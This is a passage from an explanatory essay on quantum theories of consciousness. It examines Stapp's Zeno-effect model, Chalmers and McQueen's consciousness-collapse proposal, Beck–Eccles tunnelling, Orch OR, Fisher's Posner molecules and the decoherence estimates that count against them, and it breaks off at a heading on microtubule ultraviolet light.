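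Stapp's example is a person walking through a jungle at night when a shadowy form jumps out. The person's brain may prepare to fight or to flee. Each action has what he calls a template, a pattern of brain activity that tends to produce the action if it lasts long enough. In a close call, he argues, uncertainty in the movement of calcium ions at the nerve endings could leave both templates in the brain's quantum state. Decoherence would stop the templates from interfering with each other but would not select one. In his account, the mind therefore asks whether the template for fighting is active, and nature answers yes or no.

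Stapp admits that the freedom to ask questions would achieve little by itself, because nature's answers are random. He therefore adds the quantum Zeno effect, which allows a series of questions to influence what happens even though each answer follows the Born rule. The physicists Misra and Sudarshan brought the effect to prominence in 1977. It is named after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who argued that a flying arrow cannot really be moving.

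### How measuring a system can hold it still

Take an electron in a magnetic field that turns its state steadily from "up" to "down" in a time T. If nobody measures it, its state after a time t is

cos(πt/2T) |up⟩ + sin(πt/2T) |down⟩

At time T the amplitude of "up" is zero, so an experimenter who waits until then and measures vertically will certainly find "down". Now suppose the experimenter measures ten times, at intervals of T/10. At the first measurement the amplitude of "up" is cos 9°, or about 0.988, and its probability is about 0.976. If the result is "up", the state collapses to "up" and the turning starts again from the beginning. The probability that all ten results are "up" is 0.976 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.78. For n measurements, the probability is

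[cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ

| Measurements in time T | Probability of "up" each time, if the last result was "up" | Probability that every result is "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99975 | 0.98 |

The effect depends on how the electron begins to turn. Over a short interval, the probability of finding it no longer "up" is proportional to the square of the interval's length. If the intervals are ten times shorter, the probability in each is a hundred times smaller, but there are ten times as many intervals, so the total probability falls to about a tenth.

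Measurements can also move a state. If there is no magnetic field, and the experimenter tilts the apparatus by a further 18 degrees before each of ten measurements, the electron follows the apparatus from "up" to "down" with the same probability of 0.78. Someone who controls which measurements happen, and when, can therefore strongly influence the result without violating the Born rule. In this respect, Stapp has a better answer than those who propose that the mind chooses the results.

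Stapp proposes that mental effort raises the rate at which the mind repeats its question. If the first answer to "fight?" is yes, rapid repetition keeps the template for fighting in place until the body acts on it. He thinks natural selection could favour this ability, which would give consciousness the kind of use William James was looking for.

But the electron example also shows a weakness in the proposal. If the first result is "down", rapid measurement will hold the electron in "down" just as firmly. A person who gets the answer "no" from their brain must therefore wait for the probability of "yes" to build up again before repeating the question.

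In a criticism reported by Cucu, the philosopher David Bourget estimated how often people would fail to do what they intended. He allowed about 100 milliseconds for a decision and 20 to 50 milliseconds for each attempt, with an even chance of a yes each time. That gives two to five attempts, so between 3 and 25 per cent of intended actions would fail. Stapp replied that the questions in a single effort need not feel separate and might be less than a millisecond apart, which would allow many more attempts. But questions that come fast enough to hold a yes in place will also hold a no in place, so Stapp would have to explain how the mind slows its questions after a no and speeds them up after a yes.

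According to Cucu, Stapp suggested in a 2017 book that nature's answers are biased towards what the person values. That would make our actions more reliable, but it seems to violate the Born rule, which Stapp had earlier insisted on keeping.

### What the theory claims about attention

Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard (2005), in *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology*, applied the theory to psychology and psychiatry. They proposed that conscious effort controls only the number of questions the mind asks per second, which they called attention density, and that everything else in the brain runs by itself.

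Schwartz and colleagues draw their main evidence from Harold Pashler's 1998 survey of research on attention. People can perceive several things at once, such as a colour and a tone, but they seem to plan and choose actions one at a time. In one experiment, people took an intelligence test while responding with a foot to a rapid series of high and low tones, and their mental age on the test fell from adult to eight years. A nineteenth-century finding was that mental exertion reduced the physical force a person could apply. Schwartz and colleagues explain these results by saying that deliberate actions need a rapid series of questions from one mind, which can ask only a limited number per second.

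They also point to the effects of psychological treatment on the brain. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who responded to therapy that trained them to redirect their attention showed changes in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. After therapy, people with a phobia of spiders showed changes in the prefrontal cortex and another region, which were related to how much fear they reported. Schwartz and colleagues think such results are hard to understand if willed effort is only the outcome of mechanical processes.

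These findings fit ordinary neuroscience as well as they fit the theory. A computer with one processor also queues its tasks, and no quantum effect is needed to explain that. Schwartz and colleagues object that classical physics does not predict the bottleneck, since a classical brain could just as easily have handled two decisions in parallel. But their own theory predicts it only because they add a limit on how many effortful questions a person can ask. It is also unsurprising that therapy changes the brain, since all learning presumably does. A physicalist can agree that the patients' efforts caused the changes and add that those efforts were themselves brain processes.

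Schwartz and colleagues argue that we could never trace the mind's questions back to physical causes, because the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the positions and speeds of the relevant ions precisely enough. But we also can't trace the timing of a radioactive atom's decay to physical causes, and few people conclude that a mind chooses it. Schwartz and colleagues themselves write that a person's intentions are surely related in some way to the person's past.

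### Decoherence and the Zeno effect

The most damaging criticism of Stapp is that the brain is unsuited to the Zeno effect. Physicists observe the effect in carefully controlled systems. Donald argues in *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp* that Stapp therefore needs to explain what apparatus evolution has built into our brains. This apparatus would have to test repeatedly whether a whole pattern of activity spread over many cells was still in place, and do so without disturbing the pattern.

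Stapp replies that decoherence is harmless. His *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* contains a short calculation in which repeated questions keep a system from leaving a "yes" condition. The calculation works equally well for a single quantum state and for the mixture of nearly classical states that decoherence leaves behind. The result holds only if the questions come quickly compared with the processes that would carry the brain out of the "yes" condition.

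Danko Georgiev tested Stapp's theory with computer simulations in *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014). They modelled a mind repeatedly probing a quantum brain, with and without decoherence. On timescales longer than the decoherence time, the Zeno effect broke down and the model brain behaved like a "random telegraph", a signal that jumps between two values at unpredictable moments. Stapp had dismissed an earlier criticism, objecting that it relied on the polarisation of a photon, which was too simple a model for a brain, and that it left out collapse. The new simulations therefore tested his claim more directly.

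As the electron example shows, frequent measurement helps prevent change because the risk of change grows with the square of the interval between measurements. Once the surroundings have disturbed a system many times between one measurement and the next, the risk typically grows in proportion to the interval instead. If a brain pattern then has a 1 per cent chance of breaking up in any millisecond, and the mind checks it ten times per millisecond, the risk in each interval is about 0.1 per cent and the total is still about 1 per cent. The mind would observe the pattern without making it last longer.

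Cucu puts decoherence times in the brain at around 10⁻¹² seconds or less. If the mind asked its questions half a millisecond apart, the interval would be 500 million times too long. Stapp could say that the mind asks its questions far more often, but then attention density would have little to do with any timescale psychologists have measured.

Even if the timing worked, it is unclear how much the theory would explain. In *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind*, de Barros (2014) argues that Stapp's use of the Zeno effect is circular, though he thinks the theory could be modified to avoid this. One reason to suspect circularity is that the Zeno effect is supposed to explain how a mind influences a brain, but measuring a brain already influences it.

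### Consciousness that resists superposition

In Chalmers and McQueen's model, consciousness resists being in a superposition, and the mind does not choose questions. When an electron passes through a detector, the electron, the detector and the observer's eyes become entangled in one superposition. The superposition eventually spreads to the physical correlate of consciousness, the brain states that always accompany particular experiences. It then collapses, leaving the observer with one experience and the brain, detector and electron in corresponding states. The probabilities follow the Born rule.

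In the simplest version of this model, consciousness can never enter a superposition. This would be equivalent to measuring it continuously. As the table for the electron shows, the probability of any change falls to zero as the number of measurements increases without limit. A sleeping person could never wake up, because the brain would first have to pass through a state that was almost entirely "asleep" with a tiny amplitude for "awake", and the collapse would return it to "asleep". For the same reason, consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

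Chalmers and McQueen regard this as a conclusive objection to the simple version. In *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen* (2023), they extend the problem to nearly every theory in which measurement causes collapse. If measurement can be in a superposition, the usual rule does not determine what happens. If it cannot, measurements can apparently never start or finish.

Their solution is to let consciousness enter superpositions that tend not to last. They adapt a version of spontaneous collapse by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which collapse is gradual and works like a gambling game. Two players start with 60 and 40 dollars and bet one dollar at a time on the toss of a fair coin until one of them has everything. Because the game is fair, the first player's average holding stays at 60 dollars throughout. At the end that player has either 100 dollars or nothing, so the chance of winning must be 60 per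 cent. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes in a superposition take the place of the money, so the final odds are those of the Born rule. A general equation for this kind of collapse is

dψ = [−(i/ħ) H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term comes from the Schrödinger equation. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its mean value in the present state, dW is random noise, and λ sets the rate of collapse. If the system has a definite value of A, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only the first term is left. Pearle's own theory uses the density of matter for A, while Chalmers and McQueen use consciousness.

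They therefore need a way to measure it, so they borrow the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It assigns a system a number, Φ, for how far the whole has causal powers that its separate parts lack. Two units that copy each other's state at every step have a Φ of 1, and two unconnected units have a Φ of 0. But Φ measures only the amount of consciousness. If a screen is in a superposition of green and blue, the person looking at it enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. These experiences may well have the same Φ, so a rule that only made Φ definite would leave the person in the superposition.

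Chalmers and McQueen therefore use the theory's Q-shape, a mathematical structure that is supposed to represent the whole character of an experience. The two units that copy each other have the same Φ whether one is on or both are off, but the Q-shape differs between the two states. A superposition of these states would collapse, at a rate that depends on how different the Q-shapes are.

The collapse has to be slow enough for people to wake up and fast enough for them to have definite experiences. Integrated information theory also has many critics, though another precise theory of consciousness could replace it. Experiments with quantum computers may refute the idea that very simple systems collapse in this way.

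Chalmers and McQueen also admit they cannot say clearly what a superposition of experiences would be like. It would not be like double vision, because someone with double vision reports seeing an object in two places, while someone in a superposition would report only one place or the other. They think the best option may be to treat it as an unfamiliar kind of experience, usually too brief or slight for us to notice. This is a considerable drawback, because Wigner brought consciousness into physics to avoid superposed experiences, and the improved theory still allows them, although they would be rare or small, and perhaps universal.

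### What consciousness would get to do

In this model, a definite experience of red leads to a definite brain state, which leads the person to say "I see red". The experience of choosing to raise the left hand could likewise lead to the hand going up. If we already think consciousness is a basic feature of the world, the model gives it a way to affect physical events.

But consciousness does this through collapses whose outcomes are random. Chalmers and McQueen imagine a world of "quantum zombies", beings without experience whose brain states collapse by themselves according to the same law. The zombies would behave just as we do, and would even say that they were conscious. A computer with a random number generator could reproduce the same patterns of behaviour. Chalmers and McQueen concede that "most of what this objector says is correct", but reply that consciousness still produces the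 collapse in our world, so a description of the mathematical pattern alone would leave out the actual cause.

The reply resembles Russellian monism, which can give experience a causal role without quantum mechanics, so collapse adds less than it first appears to. The model also does not answer James's question of why injuries hurt.

Chalmers and McQueen consider a stronger role for consciousness, in which collapses might follow the Born rule when we perceive something but favour intelligent choices when we act. They do not find this attractive, because it makes the theory less simple, though they think the present evidence leaves room for it. They present their model as worth exploring and do not endorse it. Both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse.

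### Why Cucu thinks dualists should look elsewhere

Cucu, who defends interactionism, argues that consciousness-collapse theories serve people who believe in a non-physical mind poorly, even apart from the trouble with energy. To make such a theory precise, its defenders have to tie conscious states strictly to brain states. But then the brain state causes the collapse, and a separate mind merely keeps track of it. If the mind can instead vary independently of the brain, it can be a cause in its own right, but the theory no longer explains how it causes collapse.

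Chalmers and McQueen disagree with the first half of this. They propose a basic law on which experience resists superposition, and another law that links brain states to experience, so that the brain state collapses too. This is a consistent way to make experience the cause of collapse. They acknowledge that no experiment could distinguish it from the version in which the brain state is the cause, so the choice between the two rests on philosophical reasons.

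Cucu dislikes the idea of superposed experiences and prefers a stream of consciousness that changes in tiny jumps. Cucu suggests that when the brain interacts with another system, the resulting collapse could produce a new conscious state instead of the old one. But interactions build up gradually, so if the collapse came immediately, the new state would have almost no amplitude and consciousness would stay frozen. For jumps to happen, the superposition has to last for a while, so the brain states that go with consciousness would be in a superposition after all.

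Free action raises a further problem. Interactionists want to say that people choose their actions, but nobody thinks that an observer chooses whether an electron is measured as spin up or spin down. The same mechanism would have to leave the result to chance in perception but let the person determine it in action, which Cucu admits may look ad hoc. The Born rule would also fix how often each action occurred in the long run, whatever the person wanted, so people who tried to raise an arm would sometimes do something else, such as stamp their feet.

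Several brain states could lead to the same action, which would make the right movement more likely but not certain. Cucu concludes that dualists must either give up this kind of freedom or accept that the laws of probability fail where minds intervene. A dualist who accepts the second option no longer needs collapse to make room for the mind, since a mind exempt from the laws of physics could also act in a Newtonian world.

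## Where in the brain quantum events might matter

The cook puts the hot dish down because certain nerve cells fire, so a quantum event in the brain can matter to the cook only if a different result would have changed which cells fired. The quantum effect must also last in warm, wet tissue for as long as the theory requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), there is no reasonable doubt that quantum events happen and have effects in brains, as in all matter. The controversy is over whether they influence the activity that goes with thinking and feeling.

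Nerve cells signal with impulses, brief changes of voltage that travel along a fibre. At a chemical synapse, a narrow gap separates the end of one fibre from the next cell. When an impulse arrives, calcium ions flow into the fibre's end, and a small packet called a vesicle may merge with the cell's outer membrane and release a chemical transmitter into the gap, a process called exocytosis. The transmitter opens channels in the next cell, making it more or less likely to fire. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles placed their quantum event in exocytosis, while Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff placed theirs in the scaffolding inside the cell. Matthew Fisher proposed molecules that would bring in extra calcium.

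### Tunnelling at the synapse

An impulse that reaches a synapse releases transmitter only some of the time. In 1992 Beck, a physicist, and Eccles proposed that this unreliability comes from quantum chance. In their model, the impulse excites part of the release machinery, and the vesicle releases its transmitter if that part gets past an energy barrier.

In classical physics, a particle without enough energy to climb a barrier never crosses it. In quantum mechanics its wave shrinks inside the barrier without quite vanishing, so there is a small probability of finding the particle on the far side. Physicists call this tunnelling. For a barrier of width L, the probability at each attempt is roughly

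P ≈ exp(−2L√(2mΔE)/ħ)

where m is the particle's mass and ΔE is the energy it lacks. Suppose the barrier is one nanometre wide and the particle lacks 0.1 electronvolts. An electron gets through in about four attempts out of 100. A proton, which is 1,836 times heavier, gets through in about one attempt out of 10⁶⁰.

Heat can also carry a particle over the barrier, because random collisions sometimes give it enough energy. At body temperature, the probability of this is roughly exp(−ΔE/kT), where kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 0.027 electronvolts. For the same barrier, it is about two in 100 attempts, whatever the particle's mass. An electron is therefore about as likely to tunnel through the barrier as to be carried over it by heat, but a proton needs heat to cross unless the barrier is much thinner.

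Beck and Eccles therefore needed something very light to do the tunnelling. The encyclopedia gives their limit as about ten electron masses for distances of several nanometres. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, report it as six proton masses for a distance of a tenth of a nanometre, and think it too strict. The two figures are consistent because the permitted mass falls with the square of the distance. A calcium ion has the mass of about 40 protons and a vesicle is far heavier, so neither could be what tunnels. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, identify the trigger as the transfer of an electron in the synaptic membrane.

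The quantum stage of the process ends within about 10⁻¹² seconds, while cellular processes take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer. The model therefore does not require a superposition to survive in the brain, so decoherence is not a problem for it.

The evidence for the quantum trigger is thin. The calculated probability of release lies between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with measurements, but a range that wide is easy to match. Models in which calcium ions drift to the release site also produce occasional failures. Temperature could in principle separate the two explanations, because thermal crossing depends strongly on temperature and tunnelling barely does, but cooling a synapse also changes almost everything else in it.

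Beck and Eccles then proposed that an intention raises the probability of release. This is the idea that Mohrhoff attacked, and they gave no further justification for it. Eccles supposed that consciousness consists of mental units, which he named psychons, each paired with a bundle of nerve-cell branches that has many synapses. Beck was more cautious, and wrote in 2001 that science by its nature cannot answer questions about the mind.

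Raising the probability breaks the Born rule, because the barrier and the particle's mass already fix that probability. Suppose an intention raises the probability of release at a synapse from 0.25 to 0.35. Changing one synapse would hardly matter, because the activity that goes with a thought involves several thousand cells. If 1,000 synapses each receive an impulse, the Born rule predicts about 250 releases, with a standard deviation of about 14. An intention acting on all of them would produce about 350, more than seven standard deviations too many. Anyone who could record all the synapses at once would therefore easily detect an influence strong enough to move the cook's arm, even on a single occasion.

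Eccles could instead have said that the intention lowers the barrier. Release would then be more likely and the Born rule would still hold, but something non-physical would have changed the energy of a molecule, which is the difficulty with Descartes's pineal gland on a smaller scale. Or he could have left every probability alone, in which case there would be 250 releases whatever the cook intended, and the intention would control only which synapses they came from. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (2024) finds a similar lack of clarity in Beck and Eccles's proposal and in Chalmers and McQueen's suggestion that conscious choices might not obey the Born rule.

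In 1999 Klaus Hepp raised a problem that remains even if the mind is left out of the account. If each synapse acts at random and independently of the others, the network behaves randomly, but mental activity goes with large groups of cells working together. Beck replied that noise can sometimes produce order, as when it lifts a weak signal over a threshold. The encyclopedia describes the problem as unsolved.

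### Gravity in the cell's scaffolding

Microtubules are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometres across, that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Each usually consists of 13 strands of the protein tubulin, whose units can take either of two shapes. Hameroff, an anaesthetist, had argued that microtubules process information. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, was looking for a place in the brain where quantum states might collapse in a new way. Their joint theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

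According to the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of both shapes at once. Each shape puts the protein's mass in slightly different places, and in general relativity a different arrangement of mass means a different geometry of space and time. Penrose holds that a superposition of two geometries is unstable, and that it collapses without any observer after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E

Here E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements, which is roughly the energy needed to pull them apart against their mutual gravity. More mass or a wider separation makes E larger and the collapse quicker. Penrose and Hameroff hold that each collapse is a moment of consciousness and leaves the tubulins in definite shapes, which then affect how the cell behaves at its synapses. This reverses Wigner's idea that consciousness causes collapse.

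In an example from Hagan and colleagues, about a billion tubulins take part and the collapse comes after half a second. A thousand nerve cells would supply that many if a tenth of their tubulin joined in. The energy E is then about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules, roughly twenty trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, suggests about 40 conscious moments a second, to match a known rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. If E grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, each moment would need about 20 billion of them, or 20,000 nerve cells.

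Penrose came to collapse through mathematics, not through a wish to give the mind room to act. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that a mathematician who knows the rules to be sound can still see that the statement is true. If so, no set of rules we know to be sound can capture everything mathematicians can see, and Penrose concludes that conscious understanding is not a computation. A computer can solve the Schrödinger equation as accurately as we like, and can imitate random collapse with a random-number generator. Penrose therefore expects the uncomputable ingredient to be in a theory of gravity and collapse that physicists do not yet have. Sánchez Cañizares (2016), in *Neuroscience and quantum mechanics*, traces the argument back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published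 a version in 1961.

The weak step is the assumption that we would know the rules to be sound. Mathematicians might follow sound rules that are too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. They also make mistakes, so their rules might be unsound. Gödel's theorem is compatible with both possibilities. Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply to understanding proofs, which is quite different from feeling pain from a hot dish.

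A collapse that is neither computable nor random would also conflict with the Born rule, for the same reason as a mind that follows reasons recorded in the brain. If the results suit the problem the person is working on, a record of that person's brain would help us predict the results better than the Born rule allows. Sánchez Cañizares notes that it is unclear in what sense the collapses are not random. He also repeats C. U. M. Smith's question of why a collapse should accompany a moment of consciousness at all.

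### Phosphorus spins and extra calcium

Fisher, a physicist, looked for something in the body that could hold a quantum state for a long time, and settled on the nucleus of the phosphorus atom. A nucleus can have spin, as an electron does, but little disturbs its spin inside the atom. Nuclei of spin ½ are especially well protected because they respond only to magnetic fields, while nuclei of higher spin also respond to the uneven electric fields in a liquid. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), hydrogen and phosphorus are the only elements essential to life that have spin-½ nuclei.

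Fisher's *Quantum Cognition* (2015) proposes a long chain of events:

1. Cells break down ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. One product is pyrophosphate, which consists of two phosphate groups joined together.
2. An enzyme splits the pyrophosphate. Fisher argues that the reaction favours pairs whose phosphorus spins are in the singlet state, so the two phosphates separate while still entangled.
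3. Each phosphate joins calcium and other phosphates to form a Posner molecule, Ca₉(PO₄)₆. Ordinary calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they form a quiet cage around the phosphorus. If the two phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled.
4. Nerve endings take in Posner molecules from outside while they recycle used vesicles.
5. Two Posner molecules in the same ending may bind, with a probability that depends on their nuclear spins. The bound pair melts and releases its 18 calcium ions.
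6. The calcium stimulates the release of more transmitter, so the next cell is more likely to fire.

If molecules in one nerve ending are entangled with molecules in another, binding in the two places becomes correlated, and distant cells might fire together more often. This would partly answer Hepp. But as with the singlet pair of electrons, entanglement correlates the results without changing the odds on either side. Nerve cells also fire together for ordinary reasons, such as shared inputs, so researchers would have to find correlations that the brain's wiring could not produce.

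*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) calls Fisher's proposal interesting but doubts that it would amount to much. The process might change reaction rates in the brain's classical network without adding anything like quantum computing. Fisher uses "quantum cognition" for any quantum process that alters how readily nerve cells fire, which is a modest requirement. His mechanism also works without a mind that chooses anything. Gambini and Pullin, who mention Posner molecules as a possible site for their entangled system, have to add the choosing mind themselves.

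### How long a quantum state lasts in the brain

Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* that a "warm, wet and noisy" brain seems hostile to delicate quantum states. Tegmark (1999) quantified the problem in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*.

Tegmark first considered a nerve cell in a superposition of firing and resting. During an impulse, about a million sodium ions cross the membrane of a long fibre, so in the superposition each of these ions is both inside and outside, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that hits one of them has a wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, short enough for the collision to reveal which side the ion is on. Each ion is hit about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a collision with any one of the million destroys the interference, so the superposition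 lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even if only one ion crossed, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, whereas an impulse takes about a thousandth of a second.

A kink is a change in electrical polarisation that travels along a microtubule. Tegmark considered a kink in a superposition of being in two places at once. The kink carries a charge of about 1,000 electrons, and the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, millions of times longer than the superposition would last.

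Hagan and colleagues, who include Hameroff, accept the figure for firing cells, but say that no current theory relies on superpositions of that kind. They also object that Orch OR does not involve kinks. In their version, each tubulin is in two shapes at once, which differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus. This separation is some seven orders of magnitude smaller than the 24 nanometres that Tegmark assumed. They also treat tubulin as having a positive and a negative end instead of a large net charge, and allow for water's weakening of electrical forces. These changes raise their estimate of the lifetime to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water keep stray ions away from a bundle of microtubules, the estimate rises to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

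They also rightly point out that Tegmark's formula implies that quantum states survive longer at higher temperatures, which is the opposite of what experience shows. But their corrected formula has the same feature, and they derive their own lifetimes from it. If this feature makes the formula unsound, there is no reason to trust either set of figures.

Most of their improvement comes from the smaller separation, which creates a problem. Atoms in a protein vibrate at body temperature over distances of around a hundredth of a nanometre, thousands of times the width of a nucleus. If the two shapes of tubulin differ by no more than the width of a nucleus, they have almost the same effect on the surrounding ions, but also on the rest of the cell. A difference large enough to change what the cell does would quickly affect the ions too. The gel would help here, because in Orch OR it shields the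 microtubules while the superposition builds up and then liquefies so that the result can affect the cell. The gel would then have to form and liquefy in step with conscious moments, up to 40 times a second.

Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, reject parts of both calculations. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark was wrong to dismiss quantum models of the brain altogether. They suggest that decoherence could take the place of gravitational collapse. The encyclopedia also cites theoretical studies showing that entanglement can persist in some hot, noisy systems if a supply of energy keeps renewing it.

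The estimates for Posner molecules have changed even more. Fisher originally estimated that their entanglement would last 21 days. *Posner qubits* (2018) reduced this to at most 37 minutes for a symmetrical molecule. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) repeated the calculation for the less symmetrical shapes the molecule is likely to take, and found that entanglement between two molecules would last less than a second. A smaller cluster, Ca₆(PO₄)₄, kept its entanglement for hundreds of seconds in the same calculations.

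| Quantum state | Estimated lifetime | Time it has to last |
|---|---|---|
| A nerve cell both firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | About 10⁻³ s, the length of an impulse |
| A kink at two places in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ s | 5 × 10⁻⁷ s, to travel along a short microtubule |
| Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s inside a gel | 0.025 to 0.5 s, until gravity causes collapse |
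| Spins in two Posner molecules | 21 days, later 37 minutes, later under 1 s | Long enough for the molecules to reach different cells |
| Spins in two smaller clusters | Hundreds of seconds | The same |

All these lifetimes are calculated, but experimenters can test some of them, for instance by replacing calcium in Posner molecules with lithium or magnesium. According to *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules* (2023), the nuclear spins of these ions might change how the phosphorus spins behave.

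Tegmark also made a more general argument, meant to cover undiscovered mechanisms. If different patterns of firing go with different experiences, any long-lasting quantum process has to interact with nerve cells to affect what we experience, and that contact would decohere it at once. This is right, but it doesn't rule out a process that stays quantum until it affects the cells. A quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads out the answer, but the answer can still depend on the quantum computation before the readout. A Posner molecule could likewise keep its entanglement until it binds, and then affect a nerve cell through the calcium it releases. The argument does count against theories in which the experience itself is a superposition spread over firing cells.

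### Chance that does not need a lasting state

Decoherence destroys interference, but it does not determine which result occurs. If quantum outcomes are open, it can be undetermined whether a molecule changes shape, even if the superposition of the two shapes lasted only 10⁻¹³ seconds. Kurita argues in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics* that Tegmark's calculation shows that nerve cells cannot work as a quantum computer, but not that classical physics describes them fully. For a short-lived quantum event to matter to the cook, though, some process must amplify it into a large one.

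The eye can amplify a single quantum event into a signal between cells. A rod, a cell we use to see in dim light, contains roughly a hundred million molecules of a light-sensitive pigment. When one of them absorbs a single photon, it changes shape and switches on many copies of a second protein. These activate an enzyme that destroys thousands of messenger molecules, which causes channels in the rod's membrane to close. The current through the membrane falls by a few per cent, enough for the next cells to register. Heat occasionally changes the shape of a pigment molecule in complete darkness, and the rod responds just as it would to a photon. But in a monkey's rod this happens only about once every two or three minutes, so real photons stand out.

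In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues tested whether people can notice a single photon. They used a light source that produces photons in pairs, so that detecting one photon showed that its partner was on the way to the volunteer's eye. Three volunteers sat in the dark through more than 30,000 trials. In each trial they said which of two intervals had contained the photon and how confident they were. The apparatus confirmed a single photon in 2,420 trials. The volunteers were right in 51.6 per cent of these, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 20. In the trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which guessing would match or beat about one time in 1,000. These are small effects from three people, but they suggest that one quantum event can affect what somebody says.

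A half-silvered mirror could give each photon an even chance of reaching a volunteer's left or right eye. If the volunteer noticed the photon and said "left", a quantum event would have determined the word. Hagan and colleagues cite the eye's response to single photons as a reason to doubt that classical physics is enough to explain the nervous system. The example shows that a brain can respond to an undetermined event. But the event happens in the mirror or the retina, nobody thinks the volunteer chooses it, and it requires no entanglement in the brain.

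Chance also enters through ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles cross the cell's membrane. In recordings, the current through a single channel jumps between zero and a fixed value at irregular moments. Most of this irregularity comes from heat, which jostles the protein from its closed shape to its open one. The review *Quantum biology* says that tunnelling may speed up the movement of ions through potassium and proton channels, and may affect the release of transmitter. However, even if tunnelling raises the average rate of a process, heat can still determine when each step happens.

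The irregularity of individual channels evens out across large numbers of them. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels and each is open half the time, about 5,000 are open at any moment, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1 per cent of the average. This variation matters only when a cell is so close to firing that a few channels make the difference, which must happen somewhere in a large brain all the time.

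Michael London and colleagues reported in 2010 that one extra impulse in a single cell of the rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer, led to about 28 extra impulses in the cells it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. In a real brain, other cells limit the total, but the exact pattern of impulses still soon differs from what it would have been. A quantum event that tipped one cell over its firing threshold could therefore change the later activity of very many others.

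This gives little support to the idea that the mind acts there. London's group concluded that the exact timing of impulses is so noisy that the cortex probably relies on the average rate of firing, which one extra impulse hardly changes. Amplification is also not directed toward any particular outcome. To lower the cook's arm by triggering a single cell, a mind would have to know how the impulse would spread through thousands of other cells, and the slightest error in its prediction would grow as fast as the impulse's effects.

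### Clarke's objection to quantum dualism

In 2014 the neuroscientist Peter Clarke used Beck and Eccles's model as a test case for the idea that a soul acts on the brain through quantum chance. He argued that the uncertainty principle allows too little freedom to affect a synapse, and that thermal noise would mask any effect it had.

If a calcium ion is somewhere within a channel one nanometre wide, the uncertainty principle makes its speed across the channel uncertain by at least 0.8 metres per second. At body temperature the same ion moves at about 440 metres per second, in a direction that changes with every collision. Cells and circuits have to work reliably despite this thermal motion, and Clarke pointed out that whatever protects them from it will also protect them from a disturbance hundreds of times smaller. He did not think that chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, would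 rescue the idea of a soul that acts on the brain, and one reason to doubt it is that chaos magnifies thermal disturbances just as much as quantum ones. Clarke accepted that some other kinds of quantum indeterminism can be much larger than this minimum, but found no evidence that they play a role in the brain.

This is a strong argument against a mind that nudges single ions. It is weaker against the claim that physics leaves brain events open, because heat and quantum chance are not entirely separate. In thermal motion, molecules collide, and a slight uncertainty in where two of them meet becomes a much larger uncertainty in their directions afterwards. Molecules in a liquid collide almost constantly, and it would not take many collisions before the quantum state no longer determined even roughly where an ion would go. If quantum outcomes are open, then much of what physiologists call thermal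 noise is probably open as well.

An interactionist could therefore follow Dimitrijević and have the mind work through ordinary noise, without tunnelling electrons, microtubules or Posner molecules. But Hepp's difficulty is greater there, since the mind would have to coordinate vast numbers of random collisions to produce one useful impulse. To respond to a single quantum event, a nervous system needs what the rod has, which is a molecule that rarely changes without such an event and a series of reactions that magnifies the change. Nobody has found anything similar at a synapse or in a microtubule that would let a nerve cell distinguish an event chosen by a mind from thermal noise.

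## What experiments show about quantum effects and consciousness

Most experiments cited in favour of quantum theories of consciousness concern molecules, and a few concern consciousness in animals or people. Finding a quantum effect in a brain protein does not show that nerve cells behave differently because of it, or that what a person feels depends on it. Interactionists also need evidence that something non-physical settles the effect's outcome. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and none of the experiments could detect a non-physical cause.

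### Ultraviolet light from microtubules

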